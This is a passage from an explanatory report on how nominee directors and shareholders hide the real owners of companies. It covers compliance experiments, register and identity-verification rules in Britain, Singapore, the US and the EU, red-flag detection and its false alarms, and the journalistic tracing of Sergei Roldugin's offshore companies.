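The experiments give less support than one might expect to money as an explanation. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014), a political science journal summary of the research, repeats that offers of a premium reduced compliance. When the customer offered to pay extra, fewer providers asked for certified documents, but slightly fewer also offered him an anonymous company, so the premium didn't clearly buy secrecy. In the bank study, it made no significant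 difference whether the company's turnover was $500,000 or $30 million.

Fear of punishment had a small effect on American firms. When emails to them mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service enforced disclosure, offers of companies without documents fell from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent, largely because more firms did not reply. Mentioning FATF had no such effect on firms elsewhere. Providers probably worry more about their own tax office than about FATF. Even bankers have had little reason to worry about prison, as convictions under the Swiss due diligence offence are rare, according to Villard.

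Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, suggest that banks fall into routines. A large bank can train thousands of employees to ask for a passport, but it is much harder to write a standard instruction for spotting a cousin who holds shares for somebody else. This explanation fits the banks' behaviour well, but it fits poorly with that of the roughly 7,000 smaller intermediaries in the same study. According to the 2021 draft, firms with few staff and few set procedures should respond more to risk, but they responded even less than the banks did.

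Reliance on introducers may explain some of that. A principal often reaches a bank through a lawyer or a formation agent, and the bank may assume this person has already checked the client. Sark's directors accepted business only from intermediaries, and Er Beng Hwa lent his name to 186 companies after Zheng told him the firm would check its clients. *Global Shell Games* describes wholesalers that support tens of thousands of companies through dozens of retailers. Someone at the end of such a chain may never speak to the owner. None of the experiments measured how often a bank skips a check because it trusts an introducer, so the evidence here comes only from individual cases.

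Some gatekeepers recognise that a customer may be a criminal and are still willing to consider the sale. One American provider told a customer with a terrorism-risk profile that the customer's business "could well be a front for funding terrorism", but indicated that he would consider the request for at least $5,000 a month. The Zurich bankers are a less clear example. The High Court found that they had deliberately failed to check, but not that they knew the money belonged to someone else.

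A provider can also carry out every check on its list and still be fooled. Pranesh's provider saw his real identity card and heard a rehearsed story. Even a bank that suspected him could not have searched his Telegram messages. A Swiss bank must turn away a customer if it has serious doubts about him, but a straw owner with a genuine passport and a sensible story may not raise any.

Questions about the source of the money are harder for a stand-in to answer. An unemployed man can supply a valid passport, but he can't easily explain where he got two million dollars. Mossack Fonseca had to offer Olszewski someone who could pass as the owner of her money, and it normally charged many times what Zheng's clients paid for a director who only had to sign. The comparison is crude because the services and countries were different, but it suggests that a bank can make a convincing stand-in much more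 expensive by asking where the money came from.

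## What do company registers now require of directors and nominees?

Company registers have often required less proof of identity than banks do. Until November 2025, a person could become a director of a British company without proving his identity to the register. According to *Closing loopholes in Companies House*, a briefing for Parliament on a reform that became law in 2023, the register listed about 4,000 beneficial owners under the age of two, including one not yet born. Companies House, the British registrar, now checks that the people on its register exist. Some other countries have instead focused on making nominees disclose whom they act for.

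### Disclose, license or ban

FATF revised Recommendation 24, its standard on company ownership, in March 2022. Countries must now act against the misuse of nominees, and the revised text suggests three approaches, which a country can combine. CFATF's *Revisions to Recommendation 24, Part 4* (2024) sets them out:

1. Nominees disclose their status and their principal's identity to the company and the register. The public should be able to see that someone is a nominee, for example from a label beside the name, but need not see the principal's name.
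2. Nominees hold a licence or belong to a regulated profession. An authority has access to the principal's name, and the nominee keeps a record of the natural person ultimately behind the arrangement.
3. The country bans nominee directors, nominee shareholders or both, and enforces the ban.

An honest nominee can easily declare his principal and carry on. But Ines, who has told the bank that she owns Marta's shares, will tell the register the same thing. CFATF therefore recommends more emphasis on penalties for false ownership declarations in cases involving informal nominees.

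A licensing authority can reject unsuitable people, inspect their files and stop them from operating. It has much less power over Ines, who doesn't run a business and would never apply for a licence.

A ban on nominees is the simplest rule to state, and it means a bank that finds a nominee agreement knows something is wrong. But a ban also deprives honest clients of a lawful service, and CFATF warns that nominees won't disappear just because the law stops providing for them.

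The legal publisher Chambers has published a comparison of six jurisdictions by Eyra Michelle Perdomo Ballesteros of the law firm Morgan & Morgan. Bermuda banned nominee directors in December 2025. The Act does not define "nominee" and relies instead on FATF's definitions, which could in principle cover a parent company's employee who sits on a subsidiary's board.

The Bahamas bans nominee directors but allows nominee shareholders who disclose their principal. The company must keep at its registered office a declaration of trust naming the beneficiary.

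In Belize, a nominee must be a manager employed by the company's registered agent, or someone the beneficial owner appoints directly. A direct appointee can apparently hold only one such post and must be physically in Belize while holding it. The British Virgin Islands requires companies to give the registrar the principal's name, but keeps the shareholder register, including any note that a shareholder is a nominee, off the public record. This confidentiality is hard to reconcile with FATF's wording on public disclosure.

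Ballesteros thinks licensing nominees is the most balanced approach and banning them is the least proportionate. She works in her firm's corporate services team, which has an interest in keeping nominees lawful, but she is right that a ban can cause problems for a foreign owner who needs a local director to comply with another law.

### What Britain asks for

British law tries to identify the person behind a nominee. Anyone who holds more than 25 per cent of a company's shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of its board, or has significant influence or control in some other way must register as a "person with significant control". *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, a government policy paper from March 2024, explains that the law treats a nominee's shares as belonging to the true owner. If Larch Freight were British, Marta would be committing a crime if she did not register.

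The 2023 Act also gave ministers the power to make nominee shareholders declare that they are nominees and name their principals. In March 2024, the government said it would consult and study the effects before using this power.

The identity rules took effect on 18 November 2025. Directors and people with significant control must verify their identity, either through the government service GOV.UK One Login or through an authorised corporate service provider. *Verify your identity for Companies House*, the official instructions, lists the documents the online service accepts, including a biometric passport from any country and a British driving licence. Users also give their current address and the year they moved in.

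According to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), new directors must verify their identity before their appointment, and new people with significant control must do so within 14 days. During a transition year that ended on 17 November 2026, existing directors had to verify by the time their company filed its next confirmation statement, the annual filing that confirms its details. Each verified person has a personal code that links them to all their roles.

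### The first convictions

On 16 September 2026, City of London Magistrates' Court fined three directors in the first identity verification cases brought by the Insolvency Service, which investigates misconduct by directors. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports that Jill White and Modinat Banjo had signed company accounts without verifying their identities. White verified hers in early September, about nine months late.

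Marc Dillon, White's fellow director, had verified his own identity. He was convicted of failing to take reasonable steps to stop her acting as a director, although he knew the law. He was fined £307, White £166 and Banjo £80. All three also had convictions for late confirmation statements.

Nobody in these cases was accused of hiding an owner. Dillon had to make sure that White verified her identity, but the check would not have required either of them to say whether someone else gave them orders.

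Meg Ogunsola of Vistra, which administers businesses for clients, told Biometric Update that damage to a director's reputation was a bigger risk than the fines. That risk may worry an established accountant more than a man who lends his name for $200, because he has less reputation to protect.

The penalties also leave the company free to operate. Brodies' *First Prosecutions For Failure To Complete ID Verification* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that an unverified director's acts remain valid. If a person with significant control fails to verify their identity, that person commits an offence, but the company and its directors do not. Brodies had seen no publicised action against such a person by early November.

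### When the transition ended

Companies House announced on 18 November that around 90 per cent of live companies had complied. The figure on 11 November was 88.1 per cent, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026), and another 11.4 per cent were on a "compliance or enforcement pathway". People had verified 12.18 million appointments, or 85.55 per cent of those due, leaving about two million overdue.

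Market Business News' *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026) notes that the 12 million are appointments, not people. Someone who directs 50 companies could account for 50 of them. An earlier government announcement, *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register*, counted individuals instead, of whom there were nearly four million at the time.

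*Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that by the end of June only 55 per cent of directors and 42 per cent of people with significant control had told Companies House that they had verified their identity. People with significant control matter more for finding hidden owners, but a slow response could as easily reflect confusion about the rules as a wish to hide.

When companies missed the deadline, Companies House began with reminders and a chance to explain, rather than mass prosecutions or closures. It plans to have every company either compliant or on its pathway by the end of March 2027. ABC Money reports 131 convictions for failing to file confirmation statements, with unverified identity as an aggravating factor. The fines totalled £32,745, about £250 per conviction. Companies House also plans to mark overdue verifications on the public register, but had given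 no start date by early December.

People who file documents on a company's behalf will not have to verify their identities until November 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *Company Law* (2026).

### What a verified name proves

Suppose Tomas verifies his identity and gives Larch Freight his code. Companies House has good evidence that Tomas exists and took part in the check, and sharing the code suggests that he agreed to be a director. Neither step shows whether he decides anything or who can dismiss him. Ines could pass the same check and still lie about who owns the shares, as she could at the bank.

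The check can prevent frauds like Lucien Ekamba-Elombe's. While bankrupt, he set up a recruitment company and appointed a man as its director without his knowledge, according to the Insolvency Service's *Newcastle recruiter made bankrupt after failing to pay council tax*. The company then obtained a £30,000 pandemic loan it was not entitled to. To do the same today, he would have to involve the other man in the check, impersonate him or get hold of his login. Getting someone's login is possible. Pranesh, for example, gave a stranger his Singpass details.

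Suzanne Harley-Davies could have passed the identity check because she was who she claimed to be. The Insolvency Service's *Four-year ban for director who neglected duties* describes her as a director of two companies in a scheme that helped business owners avoid their debts. The owners paid to have their companies sold for £1 and new directors installed. One of the two companies acquired at least 171 others while she was on its board. She said she had no part in running the scheme, and the Insolvency Service banned her for failing to exercise control.

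A person can also run a company without holding any role that requires a check. Desmond Pheby kept managing a noodle bar franchise business despite a ban on directing companies, and because he was not registered as a director, checks on registered directors would not have covered him. In a civil case about the company, he relied on a false employment document that described him as a £12-an-hour "Franchise Relationship Manager", according to the Insolvency Service's *Noodle bar boss sentenced after ignoring company director ban* (2026).

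Infor.pl's *Koniec anonimowości dyrektorów brytyjskich spółek*, a Polish guide for owners of British companies, is more optimistic. It argues that verification makes nominee directors harder to sustain, because it ties a real person to each role and banks may ask questions if someone else is visibly in charge. This seems right for invented directors and for people who hold many appointments. A single code for each person should make bulk directors much easier to count than they were on Sark, but it does little about a cousin who fronts for one company.

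### Singapore, the United States and the European Union

Since June 2025, Singapore's Corporate Service Providers Act has required businesses that provide corporate services in or from Singapore to register with ACRA, the company registrar. A person may act as a nominee director by way of business only if a registered provider arranges the appointment and has judged the person fit and proper. Companies must also tell ACRA who their nominees are and whom they act for. The public can see that a director is a nominee, but only the authorities can see the name of the person or company behind the nominee.

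Under these rules, a provider would have to decide whether someone like Er Beng Hwa was fit to be a director. But Zheng, who recruited him, might well have decided that he was. The rule is more useful after the appointment, because ACRA can ask a provider to justify its decision without first proving what the nominee knew.

The United States has instead loosened its requirements. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. The Act excluded nominees from the definition of an owner, so companies had to name the person a nominee acted for. In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Now only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state have to report, and they can leave out American owners.

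Oddly, under the interim rule a company has to report a foreign principal to FinCEN only if it was formed abroad. Larch Freight would report nothing if Marta formed it in Delaware, but it would have to report her if she formed it in England and registered it in New York. The rule left the Act in place, so FinCEN could require American companies to report again without a new law from Congress.

From 10 July 2027, the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will require nominee directors and shareholders to keep current information about their principal and the principal's beneficial owners, and to give it to the company, which must pass it to the national ownership register. Anyone who owns 25 per cent or more of a company will count as a beneficial owner, whereas in Britain a person must own more than 25 per cent.

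Fewer people can read these registers than in 2022. In November of that year, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened them to everyone, ruling that it interfered too seriously with owners' privacy. A 2024 directive restores access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaign groups that work on financial crime. Member states had until July 2026 to put that access into national law.

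| Where Larch Freight is formed | What the law asks for | Who could see Marta's name if everyone told the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Marta registers as the person in control and verifies her identity | Anyone |
| Singapore | The company reports its nominees and their principal | The authorities |
| United States | No report to FinCEN under the 2025 interim rule | Nobody, through FinCEN's ownership reports |
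| European Union, from July 2027 | Nominees inform the company, which informs the register | The authorities, firms making required checks and people with a legitimate interest |

### Privacy and cost

The European court's worry about privacy is reasonable, and Singapore addresses it by publishing the nominee's status but giving the principal's name only to officials. That would protect a founder who has a stalker. *ECSH52200*, British official guidance, treats property developers' use of nominees as lawful, but Singapore's approach would protect developers less, because the nominee label might still warn a landowner that somebody richer is behind the offer. The larger drawback of a closed register is that outsiders can't spot false entries, and officials may not look for them.

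Identity checks raise a different privacy worry, since millions of people must trust a government system with their documents. Companies House (2025) replied that the One Login programme consulted Britain's cyber security agency before any staff worked on components offshore, and that security-cleared staff in Britain reviewed code written overseas before release. These official assurances do not rule out a future breach.

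The identity checks are free online, though a service provider may charge. Companies House says 86 per cent of customers found them straightforward, but *Has Companies House ID verification worked?*, by the accountants Hillier Hopkins, describes problems with One Login and extra difficulty for directors without biometric passports. Companies may also have to change their paperwork. Gardner Leader's *Are Your Shareholders' Agreement And Articles Of Association Fit For Purpose* (2026) warns that many agreements let an investor appoint a director with immediate effect, which the law no longer allows if the director's identity is unverified.

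Lord Vaux proposed that anyone holding 5 per cent or more of a company as a nominee should have to declare it and name the principal. A minister said this could easily cost the economy more than £100 million a year, and the government argued that criminals would ignore the rule. The parliamentary briefing disputed the burden, saying that private companies have two shareholders on average, each of whom would only have to tick one more box. It also questioned the £100 million figure, because nobody knew how many nominees there were. Without that number, it is also hard to say what the rule would achieve.

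The government also argued that existing law already required the real owner to register. But if Marta split the shares equally among five nominees, none of them would hold enough to have to register, and she could stay hidden by not registering herself. Lord Vaux's rule would have required all five to declare her as the real owner, so she would have had to trust every one of them to break the law.

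## Which warning signs reveal a nominee, and how reliable are they?

Even if all five of Marta's nominees lied, a bank might still notice that each owns exactly 20 per cent of Larch Freight, knows nothing about haulage and can't say why they invested. Such signs, or red flags, make a hidden principal more likely but don't prove that there is one.

FATF and Egmont Group's *Annex E. Indicators of Concealed Beneficial Ownership* (2018) lists 27 numbered indicators, several of which are themselves long lists. The indicators come from 106 case studies of concealment and from discussions with investigators and businesses. These sources don't show how often honest companies have the same signs.

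### The person, the company, the money and the papers

A principal usually chooses a nominee for his name and his willingness to sign, so the nominee may be too young, poor or inexperienced to be a believable owner. Warning signs include transactions that seem strange for someone's age, income that doesn't match his assets, and "limited business acumen" in a person with large business interests. Karel, a driver, would struggle to explain how he could afford a lorry yard. Another is a customer who insists on dealing through an intermediary, perhaps because only the intermediary can answer the bank's questions.

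Warning signs in a company's records often result from efforts to save money. A company that exists only to hold a bank account doesn't need staff or premises, and a service provider can cut its costs by using one address and a few directors for hundreds of clients, as happened on Sark. Other signs, such as several shareholdings just below the level at which a bank looks more closely, result from efforts to avoid checks.

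FATF and the Egmont Group list new companies as a warning sign only when they quickly receive large sums and pass them on, or when their first directors soon resign. A recent formation date alone would be a weak sign, because around 800,000 companies joined the British register in 2023, according to *How to screen Companies House for corruption red flags* by the British accountancy body ICAEW. Barrow, an analyst who ranked one day's new companies by risk, said that about half of new companies are struck off without filing anything else. He thought this was too many for business failure to explain.

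The money has to get back to the principal or go wherever she wants it, so the company's account may stay close to empty despite frequent payments, as Strandway's did. The company may also pay for her personal purchases, or receive a loan with no written agreement, security or regular interest because she is really lending to herself. Someone who signs for large transfers but has no recorded stake in the company may be the principal, or may be its bookkeeper.

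The list includes documents that protect the principal and the nominee from each other, such as nominee agreements, unexplained powers of attorney and clauses that shield someone from liability. Marta is unlikely to show hers to the bank. The list also includes relatives who appear as owners but have no part in the business, and invoices for work nobody did.

Many indicators apply only when the customer has no good explanation. A bank clerk can ask for one, but software that searches a register has only the recorded facts.

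### How software finds the signs

The simplest method is to use software to group companies by address, count each person's directorships and calculate directors' ages from their dates of birth. Fortune (2024) reports that Moody's, a financial data company, screened about 472 million companies and found thousands of directors under five. It also found 22,000 entities registered at Egypt's pyramids, and one person with 5,751 roles at 2,883 entities. Some of these are probably typing errors, and the person with 5,751 roles could be a professional nominee with lawful clients.

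Other methods follow the links between people and companies, starting with one director, finding all her companies, then finding those companies' other directors, and so on. *Who Sits Where?* (2026) applies this method to a dataset of more than 50,000 directors and 85,000 companies in India. It found that 58.6 per cent of the directors sat on at least two boards and 17 per cent on exactly two, so about 42 per cent sat on three or more. The researchers had selected the data, so these figures may not hold for Indian directors in general, but a bank that treated a second directorship as suspicious would have flagged most of the directors in this dataset.

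The people who check a register also need to know what a normal record looks like. Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, explain that checks on one company's record can miss false information that several companies report consistently. They therefore looked for unusual patterns across the whole British register, such as companies with no recorded owner or people linked to an exceptionally large number of companies. A split of 99 per cent to 1 per cent might also mean that one owner is only symbolic. But they found that most recorded holdings were in the 75 to 100 per cent range, which suggests that many companies have a single owner. Ines would therefore look normal if she claimed all of Larch Freight's shares.

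Warning signs are more useful in combination. Open Ownership's *Leveraging information about ownership networks to improve taxation* describes a British fraud that used many tiny companies, each with a few temporary workers, to claim tax relief meant for small employers. British directors resigned, and residents of the Philippines replaced them. One Filipino director would not have been suspicious, but tax investigators who were studying non-resident directors noticed many Filipinos with companies at the same registered offices. They used register data to produce monthly lists of suspect companies and the links between them. In Denmark, the company registrar and the tax agency have built a model that uses ownership data to flag companies at risk of VAT fraud.

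Tax Policy Associates (2025) found that British companies without a UK director were 17 times more likely to show signs of fraud than companies with one. The study counted signs rather than confirmed fraud, so the result mostly shows that some red flags tend to occur together. Most companies without a UK director could still show no signs. If the rate were 1 per cent among companies with a UK director, it would be 17 per cent among those without one.

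### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a register contains 1,000,000 companies, and 1 per cent of them have a nominee who conceals the principal. A test catches 80 per cent of those companies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the true share.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing nominee | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
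| No concealing nominee | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8,000 of the 57,500 flagged companies, or about 14 per cent, have a concealing nominee. The test still has some value, because a flagged company is 14 times more likely than an average one to have such a nominee. But if each company took two hours to check, reviewing them all would keep 60 people busy for a year.

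Catching more of the guilty companies would barely help. If the test caught all 10,000, about 17 per cent of the companies it flagged would be guilty. If it still caught 80 per cent but wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the other companies, the figure would rise to 45 per cent.

The register could also run a second test on the flagged companies. If this test were just as accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, it would leave 6,400 true alarms and 2,475 false ones, so 72 per cent of the remaining alarms would be right. The two tests together would miss 3,600 concealing nominees. In practice the mistakes are often related. An honest client of a large service provider may share both its address and its directors with hundreds of other companies, so checking for the second sign adds little. Bank transfers are probably a better second test because they don't depend on who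 formed the company.

### A test on three million companies

Jofre, Bosisio and colleagues (2021), in *Money laundering and the detection of bad companies*, ran into this problem with real data. They studied 3,064,089 companies in nine European countries and scored each one on three measures:

- the number of steps between the company and its ultimate owners, compared with similar companies
- the share of people and companies in the ownership chain with links to countries on official tax or money-laundering lists
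- the share of ultimate owners that were trusts, foundations or similar bodies with no identifiable person behind them

The confirmed cases came from a commercial database of sanctions, arrests, court judgments and other enforcement measures. The researchers used the three scores and each company's country and industry to train several models on 80 per cent of a sample, then tested them on the other 20 per cent. Logistic regression, a standard method that turns such scores into a probability, was always among the best.

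Confirmed cases were so rare that a model could have been almost perfectly accurate by labelling every company clean. The researchers therefore used samples in which half the companies were confirmed cases. The last column below shows the calculated results if the logistic regression models performed as well on the full set of companies as they did on these samples.

| What the model looked for | Confirmed cases | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Correct alarms in the test | Correct alarms among all companies |
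|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on the company | 117 | 83% | 13% | 87% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Enforcement against the company | 2,677 | 68% | 27% | 72% | 1 in 460 |
| Sanctions on an owner | 1,950 | 88% | 15% | 86% | 1 in 270 |
| Enforcement against an owner, without Britain | 29,056 | 62% | 44% | 59% | 1 in 65 |

A bank could improve these odds by flagging only the highest-scoring companies, but it would then miss more of the confirmed cases.

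For 51 per cent of the British companies, the database linked at least one owner to enforcement measures, and the model did little better than chance. Jofre and colleagues suggest that better coverage of Britain may partly explain the high figure, which seems more likely than criminals owning half the country's companies. In *Financial crime risk assessment*, Jofre, Bosisio and Riccardi (2024) later studied 2.6 million firms in eight countries, which matches the size of the earlier sample without Britain. They again report that the warning signs predict crime well.

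The result for sanctioned companies may overstate the model's accuracy. Because there were only 117 of these companies, the researchers sampled them repeatedly to create 1,170 cases. If they did this before dividing the sample, as their description suggests, the same company could have appeared in both the training and test data. The model may also have learned a lot from the country alone, since Dutch firms made up 32 per cent of the sanctioned companies but only 9 per cent of the others.

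The study also measured how complicated a company's ownership was, not whether its owner was a nominee. If Ines, a local woman, held all of Larch Freight's shares in her own name, the company would get the lowest risk score on all three measures, because it would be one step from its recorded owner and have no foreign links or trusts.

### What the links cannot reveal

More powerful software doesn't necessarily solve this. Bingham (2026), in *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, used the offshore records that ICIJ published from leaks such as the Panama Papers. Bingham removed the 84,172 links between a company and a person named as its beneficial owner, then tested whether software could identify the owners from the remaining addresses, formation agents, directors and shareholders. For each company, the software had to choose between the real owner and a decoy with a similar number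 of remaining links, so a guess would be right half the time.

About 20.6 per cent of the owners had no other link in the records. The software did exactly as well as guessing on these owners, and Bingham proves that no method using only the pattern of links could do better. Suppose Marta and a thousand strangers each appear once, and the software has no access to their names. Once their ownership links are removed, nothing distinguishes them, so the software has to give them all the same score. It scored only slightly better, at 56 per cent, for owners with one remaining link. It scored 96 per cent for owners with more than 40 links, but only 176 of the 84,172 cases had that many.

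Bingham also shows how a badly designed test can make such software look much more accurate than a bank would find it in practice. About three-quarters of the owners had no path to their company through the remaining records. If every decoy is connected to the company, the software can pick whoever is unconnected, and its score rises from 0.58 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

Service providers are much easier to find than individual nominees. The busiest 1 per cent of intermediaries accounted for 62.7 per cent of the links between companies and the firms that formed them, and one address could connect about 37,000 people and companies. Most individual nominees appeared only once or twice, so a search for people with hundreds of directorships would miss them.

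### Which signs can a principal remove?

The FATF and Egmont Group list of warning signs is public, so principals can read it too, and some signs cost almost nothing to remove. A company that uses a free email address can buy its own domain, and one with no website can put one up. A check that depends on such details will mostly catch careless people and honest small businesses.

Other changes only replace one sign with another. An older shelf company avoids the recent formation date, but its records show years of inactivity followed by a sudden burst of payments, which is another listed sign. Spreading companies among more nominees makes each nominee look less suspicious, but the principal has to find and pay more people. In Singapore, two recruits directed 109 companies. Giving each recruit only one company would have required 109 recruits, any of whom might have gone to the police.

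The most durable signs are those the principal can't remove without giving up money or control. If she stopped emptying the account, the money would stay where the nominee legally controls it. If she hired drivers and paid their taxes, she would be running a real haulage firm. A nominee can memorise answers for a video call, as Pranesh did, but he is harder to prepare for a banker who asks why fuel costs doubled in March.

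The European study can't show how quickly principals adapt, because its ownership data and confirmed cases both date from June 2019. A fairer test would be to train a model on one year's cases and check whether it finds cases from later years.

### Honest clients with the same signs

A company that isn't hiding anyone can still match several indicators. A designer who works from home may have no employees, use a free email address and register her company at her accountant's office. A family firm may list a daughter as an owner although she works elsewhere. Companies without a UK director are also lawful, and many presumably belong to people who live abroad.

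A false alarm can harm honest companies and people. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Annex 1. Red Flags for Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2021) gives banks a version of the FATF list and says that such behaviour should prompt them to investigate further, to consider closing or refusing an account, and to consider reporting the customer to the authorities. In the invented example, a bank that refused every flagged company an account without investigating further would turn away six honest companies for every one with a concealing nominee. Bingham warns that false claims to have unmasked an owner can have "real consequences for the people they name".

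Banks would prevent much of this harm by asking questions before closing an account, since the designer can show her contracts and a parent company can explain its subsidiaries. But some honest customers have fewer documents. Someone who started a shop with an uncle's savings may have no written loan agreement. The bank could instead ask for the uncle's bank statements, which would show whether he had the money and sent it.

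## How do investigators and journalists trace control through a nominee?

Investigators and journalists have to find out who is behind a company, whereas a bank that doubts a customer's story can just refuse the account. They mainly do this by setting aside the names on the register and asking who gives the company its instructions, who pays for its assets, who benefits from them and who can dismiss the people in charge. If the answers all lead to Marta, it matters little that Tomas is Larch Freight's director and Ines holds the shares.

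| Question | Evidence that would point to Marta | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the instructions? | Emails telling Tomas what to sign, a power of attorney, her logins to the bank account | She manages the firm for its owner |
| Who pays? | She supplied the money for the lorries as a loan, and nobody has repaid it | She is a patient lender |
| Who benefits? | The company pays her rent, or she uses its property | The benefits are part of her salary |
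| Who can dismiss Tomas? | His undated resignation letter, her option to buy Ines's shares | They are security for a genuine loan |

This evidence is much harder to explain all together than piece by piece, unless it has a single cause. But a genuine lender might hold the loan agreement, the option and the resignation letter, so those three documents together may prove only that Marta lent the money. Her use of the bank account would be better evidence of control, because lenders don't normally decide which of a borrower's bills to pay.

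Companies with different owners may also share an email system, an internet connection or an office. This can show that the same people run them, but not whom those people work for.

### From leaked file to published finding

Journalists can't order a bank or a lawyer to hand over documents, so they often depend on leaks. ICIJ's Offshore Leaks project of 2013 used internal files from offshore service providers. The Panama Papers followed in 2016, with 11.5 million records from Mossack Fonseca (Hardy, 2016, *Putin's friend explains funds listed in the Panama Papers*). Cyprus Confidential, in 2023, used files from service providers in Cyprus, where many rich Russians kept companies.

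Software first has to turn scanned pages into searchable text. A search for one spelling can still miss a person, especially if the name comes from another alphabet. *The Secret Caretaker* (2016), an article by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative newsrooms, spells the surname of its subject, the cellist Sergei Roldugin, both "Roldugin" and "Rodulgin". Two people can also share a name, so reporters compare dates of birth, passport numbers and addresses.

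Reporters then connect the names in a graph, much as software links the directors on a company register. Suppose Marta's name is not in Larch Freight's leaked file. The file shows that Larch owes 480,000 euros to Birch Finance, and Birch's file contains Marta's power of attorney. Someone who read only the Larch file would miss her, but the graph connects her to Larch through Birch.

A leaked contract may be a draft, a forgery or a deal that nobody carried out, so reporters check it against public records. Official Russian statistics listed a Cypriot company, Med Media Network, among the owners of Video International, Russia's largest seller of television advertising. The Panama Papers showed that Med Media belonged to a company owned by the cellist Roldugin. Reporters needed both records to connect Roldugin to Video International. OCCRP puts the stake at 20 per cent, and ICIJ's *All Putin's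 Men* (2016) puts it at 12.5 per cent.

Before publishing, reporters ask the subject for comment. The reply may correct a mistake or offer an innocent explanation, and it puts the subject's account on record so that others can check it.

### The cellist's companies

Roldugin, whose Swiss accounts led to the conviction of four bankers, told the New York Times in 2014 that he was not a businessman and didn't have millions. But Mossack Fonseca's files list him as the owner of Sonnette Overseas, in the British Virgin Islands, from 2007 to 2012, and of International Media Overseas (IMO), in Panama.

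Roldugin doesn't seem to have run either company. Employees of Bank Rossiya, a St Petersburg bank partly owned by friends of Vladimir Putin, managed the network, and the executive who set up Sonnette described Roldugin as "assigned" to it, according to ICIJ. Rich people often let a banker run their companies, but the banker doesn't normally choose the owner. A manager at the bank complained to Mossack Fonseca that it was difficult to get Roldugin to sign documents. Oleg Gordin, a businessman, held a power of attorney over some of the companies' accounts, and The Insider reports that he could sign on IMO's Swiss account.

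The payments made little commercial sense. In 2010 IMO agreed to buy shares in Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. Mossack Fonseca received the contract and its cancellation on the same day, and the cancellation earned IMO $750,000. In July 2007 Sonnette borrowed $6 million from a company connected to Alexei Mordashov, a steel magnate, and about a month later the lender wrote off the debt for $1. In 2011 IMO paid $1 for the right to collect $200 million. Experts told Novaya Gazeta, a Russian newspaper working with OCCRP, that many of the share deals may never have happened and that such contracts often exist to explain payments from other sources. Mordashov declined to discuss the deals.

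Sonnette also owned 15 per cent of Avto Holdings, which had acquired the right to appoint and dismiss the director of Avtoinvest, a large shareholder in the truck maker Kamaz. Sonnette's stake was too small for it to dismiss the director by itself. Avto Holdings could also take 95 per cent of Avtoinvest's dividends and buy the company for $100,000. That price looks very low, since the German carmaker Daimler paid $250 million for 10 per cent of Kamaz in 2008. Ruben Vardanyan, who chaired the investment bank behind Avtoinvest, said the project consisted of "commercial arm's length transactions".

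Most of the network's money moved through another company, Sandalwood Continental. Sandalwood borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars without security from RCB, a Cypriot bank backed by a Russian state bank. RCB denied being a "pocket" for Russian officials and said it had always complied with money-laundering rules.

Sandalwood's directors were nominees from Mossack Fonseca. In September 2009, a Bank Rossiya manager wanted them to approve a $103 million loan. Jürgen Mossack, a founder of the law firm, worried in an email that "we could be witnessing payments of questionable origin and purpose". The manager supplied a letter of indemnity, a repayment schedule and other papers, and the firm went ahead, earning $2,030.

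### Did the companies serve Putin?

The contracts and emails are good evidence that Roldugin's companies received money on terms no ordinary business would offer, and that Bank Rossiya's staff arranged the deals. Reporters inferred that he was a front man for a group of Putin's friends and perhaps for Putin himself. The evidence that he was a front is fairly strong, because other people chose him, signed for him and decided what his companies did.

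The evidence about Putin is much weaker. It includes his friendship with the people involved and cheap loans to the owner of Igora, a ski resort where his younger daughter reportedly married. Karen Dawisha, a political scientist, found it inconceivable that the network could have existed without his knowledge and support. But his name does not appear in Mossack Fonseca's files. ICIJ cites recordings and witnesses as evidence that Putin's confidants avoid saying his name, using pseudonyms or pointing to the sky instead. This habit may explain why his name is missing from the files, but it would also be missing if he had nothing to do with the companies.

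Some of the coverage went further than the evidence. OCCRP wrote that Roldugin "has billions", while its partner ICIJ thought he might not be the true beneficiary. OCCRP also called Sandalwood his company, though ICIJ names Gordin as its owner on paper. ICIJ and its partners calculated that about $2 billion had passed through the network between 2008 and 2013, but Hardy reported this as an allegation that Roldugin had $2 billion in offshore accounts. The amount that passes through a network can be much larger than what its companies own, because a company that owns almost nothing can borrow $100 million and lend it out the same day.

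When reporters questioned Roldugin in his dressing room after a concert, he said he had to "find out what I can say and what I can't". A nominee might say this, but so might anyone who wanted to see a lawyer first. He also said the money helped pay for a music school.

Roldugin later told state television that Russian businessmen had donated money for musical instruments, according to The Moscow Times (2016). He dismissed any suggestion that he was safeguarding assets for Putin, OCCRP reports. Putin said Roldugin was a minority shareholder in a Russian company, not a billionaire, according to Meduza's *Putin finally comments on Panama Papers, saying Washington is behind it all* (2016). Putin also said that Roldugin had bought two violins and two cellos, including a Stradivarius costing about $12 million, according to Arab News' *Putin admits Panama Papers ‘accurate,’ blames Washington*.

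Donations would explain why the other side lost money on every share trade that Novaya Gazeta reviewed, but not why a donor would disguise a gift to young musicians as a cancelled purchase of oil shares, or why Sonnette needed influence over a truck maker.

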